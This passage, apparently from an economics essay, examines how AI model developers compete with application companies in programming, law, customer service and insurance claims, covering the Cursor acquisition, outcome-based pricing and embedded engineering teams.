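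The purchase immediately put Cursor's access to other developers' models at risk. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28, gave notice that the company would stop supplying models on November 12 and would provide no new ones in the meantime. OpenAI cited past breaches of contract by Musk's companies. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and it said 76 days was the longest notice the contract allowed.

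OpenAI then extended the November deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their output, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build the same week, and the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family alongside SpaceX's own Grok models.

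Both threats to supply followed a takeover, or a reported takeover, by a competing developer, rather than the launch of Claude Code or of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An application company that sells itself to one developer may therefore lose access to the others' models. OpenAI's refusal to provide future models was almost as serious as the cutoff, because customers move to newer models quickly. A buyer of claims software can ask what notice period the supplier's contract with its model developer sets, what happens after a change of ownership, and whether the contract guarantees access to new models.

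### Law

Harvey, the best-known legal start-up, had about $190 million of annual recurring revenue in early 2026. Investors valued it at $11 billion in March, about 58 times that revenue. It began with OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025, so no single developer can easily force worse terms on it.

Unlike Harvey, Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions with editors' notes. In 2023 it also bought the legal AI company Casetext for $650 million to get its assistant, CoCounsel. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* reports that lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent 4,000 hours preparing about 30,000 legal questions to fine-tune CoCounsel. At $300 an hour, that work would cost $1.2 million, which any frontier developer could afford. The training set is therefore a poor barrier to entry, but a competitor would need decades of editing to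 rebuild Westlaw.

Model developers have entered the legal market at low cost. On January 30, 2026, Anthropic published a set of plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one that reviews contracts and sorts confidentiality agreements. The legal plugin consists largely of written instructions and connections to other software, and Anthropic told users to have a lawyer check the results. It competes most directly with simple tools for in-house legal departments. A law firm that needs citations it can rely on in court still needs a separate source of case law.

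Legal work is slow to check. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a cited case exists, but a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until the parties dispute it years later. Developers therefore get much less useful feedback from legal work than from code, which passes or fails its tests. Buyers also find it harder to tell whether a cheaper product is good enough, which favours suppliers they already trust.

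### Customer service and payment by result

The start-up Sierra competes in customer service with vendors that already hold the records. Sierra passed $100 million of annual recurring revenue in November 2025, less than two years after its launch. Salesforce reported about $800 million for its Agentforce agents a few months later. Salesforce's figure may include spending that customers moved from other products.

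Sierra and Salesforce also charge differently. Sierra charges mainly for outcomes, such as a resolved complaint or a prevented cancellation. Salesforce started at $2 per conversation in 2024 and added a price of $0.10 per action in 2025. Intercom priced its Fin agent at $0.99 per resolution. Under outcome pricing, the application company pays for failed attempts.

Who gains depends on how an outcome is defined. Intercom counted a resolution when the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, and also when the customer left without asking for more help. Some people leave because they have given up. Suppose an agent handles 100 conversations, solves 60 problems, and frustrates 10 customers into leaving. At $0.99 per resolution, the supplier bills $69.30 for 70 resolutions, or $1.16 per problem solved. If those 10 customers phone later and each call costs $6 of staff time, the cost rises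 to $2.16 per problem solved.

A supplier can also improve its count by passing hard cases to people immediately, or by steering customers towards questions that the agent answers well. The buyer can manipulate the count too by sending only its most difficult cases. Under a fairer contract, the buyer pays nothing for a case if the same customer returns about the same problem within, say, two weeks, and can check a random sample of cases.

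Even with an honest count, paying only for correct drafts may give the application company a weak incentive to avoid errors. Suppose the insurer pays $3.19 for each claim draft that needs no correction, which averages the same $3 per claim as before at a 6% error rate. If errors rise to 8%, the application company loses about $0.06 per claim, while the insurer spends an extra $0.20 on corrections. To bear the whole cost, the application company would need to pay a penalty of about $7 for each additional error, on top of the lost fee.

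### How the three markets differ

| | Programming | Law | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the context | The customer, mostly in code files that any tool can read | Law firms and clients hold documents, publishers hold annotated case law | The customer database, order system and help pages |
| How easily buyers can check results | Quickly, by running tests | Slowly, by expert review | Partly, by whether the customer returns |
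| What developers sell | Complete products such as Claude Code and Codex | Plugins and general assistants | Mostly models and tools for building agents |
| Who is ahead | Companies that train models | Publishers and specialists | Established vendors and specialists |

Programming combined the conditions most favourable to a model developer selling its own application. Any tool could access the files, feedback was fast, and the model developers' own staff were expert users. It was also a large market with high token use, so a model developer gave up a lot by leaving the application to others.

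Claims handling looks more like a mixture of law and customer service. The official records are in another company's database, routine payments are fairly easy to check, and a wrong decision on an injury claim may be discovered only in court. A developer would therefore probably start with claims for windscreens and lost luggage. Cheaper models also do well on these claims, so the developer would face strong price competition.

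### The fall in software shares

Investors made a much broader judgement in early 2026. Software shares had been falling for months, and on January 29 SAP and ServiceNow fell sharply after reporting results. Anthropic released its Cowork plugins the next day. On February 3, Thomson Reuters fell about 16% and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell about 14%. Bloomberg put the day's losses across software, financial and asset management shares at about $285 billion. Two days later, Anthropic put out another release, which it said was better at financial analysis and spreadsheets. That release hurt financial services shares, according to The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges*.

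The legal plugin was probably the trigger but not the whole cause. It was too simple to replace Westlaw, and it had no revenue that could explain the loss. More likely, investors saw how cheaply a developer could enter a new field and lowered their estimate of what many vendors would earn ten years later. They may also have been selling shares that were already expensive. A one-day fall isn't enough to tell these reasons apart, and it is weak evidence about the vendors' current customers, most of whom had contracts.

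A recovery in these share prices would not by itself show that the fear of entry had passed, because a price can rise with expected earnings even as investors become more doubtful about the distant future. Suppose a vendor's share fell from $100 to $80 while analysts still expected earnings of $4 a share, so the price went from 25 times earnings to 20. If the share later recovers to $90 and expected earnings have grown to $5, the price has regained half of its loss, but the multiple has fallen further, to 18.

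### Engineers placed with customers

The plugins were cheap because they left the difficult work to the buyer, who still has to connect the claims database, agree on the rules and persuade the handlers to use the result. Developers have now begun to sell that work too. The Information reported that OpenAI would hire hundreds of AI consultants to support Frontier, its platform for business agents, introduced in February 2026. In May, OpenAI set up a separate deployment company with more than $4 billion from investors and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers who work in customers' offices. The same month, Anthropic announced a similar business with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, backed by about $1.5 billion.

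Besides investing in these ventures, private equity firms can encourage the hundreds of companies they own to become customers. This gives a developer access to mid-sized businesses that its own sales staff would take years to reach.

The work is expensive, though. Five engineers who each cost $300,000 a year would cost $750,000 for six months at an insurer. Spread over three years, that is $0.25 a claim for an insurer with a million claims a year, which raises the share a developer needs in the entry calculation from 29% to 42%. For an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, it is $2.50 a claim, more than the price of the product. A developer can lower the cost by reusing what the engineers built for the first insurer, but by then it has become an application company, with the staff and margins of one.

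The developer might accept those margins because of what its engineers learn and install. They see which tasks matter, write the instructions, and can place the notes and connections inside the developer's products. An insurer that hires them should own the instructions and test cases, and require the finished system to run on a second model before it pays the last instalment.

### The case that specialists last

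Small markets protect many specialists from model developers. Ten million claims at $3 each bring in $30 million a year, or 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A developer has far better uses for its best engineers, and the market for programming tools was worth entering largely because it was many times bigger. The small market is a strong reason not to build a dedicated claims product, but a weaker reason not to offer a general agent with a claims plugin, which costs little to offer and needs no separate sales force.

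A specialist can also mix models, while a developer normally builds its product on its own models. If an open-weight model settles 80% of the claims at $0.10 each and a frontier model handles the rest at $1, the specialist's average model bill is $0.28 per claim. The developer's product costs $0.50 per claim in computing alone. The specialist's advantage lasts only while the cheap model is as accurate as the frontier model on simple claims, and the developer could copy the approach by using a smaller model of its own.

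An insurer may care most about responsibility, because the regulator and the courts hold it accountable for wrongly refused claims. It needs a supplier that can explain decisions, keep the rules up to date and fix mistakes. A general developer could do this, but it would have to do it in every field it entered, while a specialist has only one field to cover.

Cursor is the obvious evidence on the other side. It had customers, brand recognition, several suppliers, good data from its users and its own model, but still sold itself to a company that trains models and owns computing infrastructure. However, programming gave model developers unusually easy access to the context, and Cursor's shareholders received $60 billion in stock. Specialists and the vendors that hold records have so far done better in law and customer service, although model developers entered both fields later and with simpler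 products.

An application company can look for warnings that a model developer may launch a competing product. A developer that hires claims experts, publishes a connector to the main claims databases or sends its engineers to a large insurer has probably begun to calculate whether to enter the market. The application company then has perhaps a few months to get a second model running on live claims.
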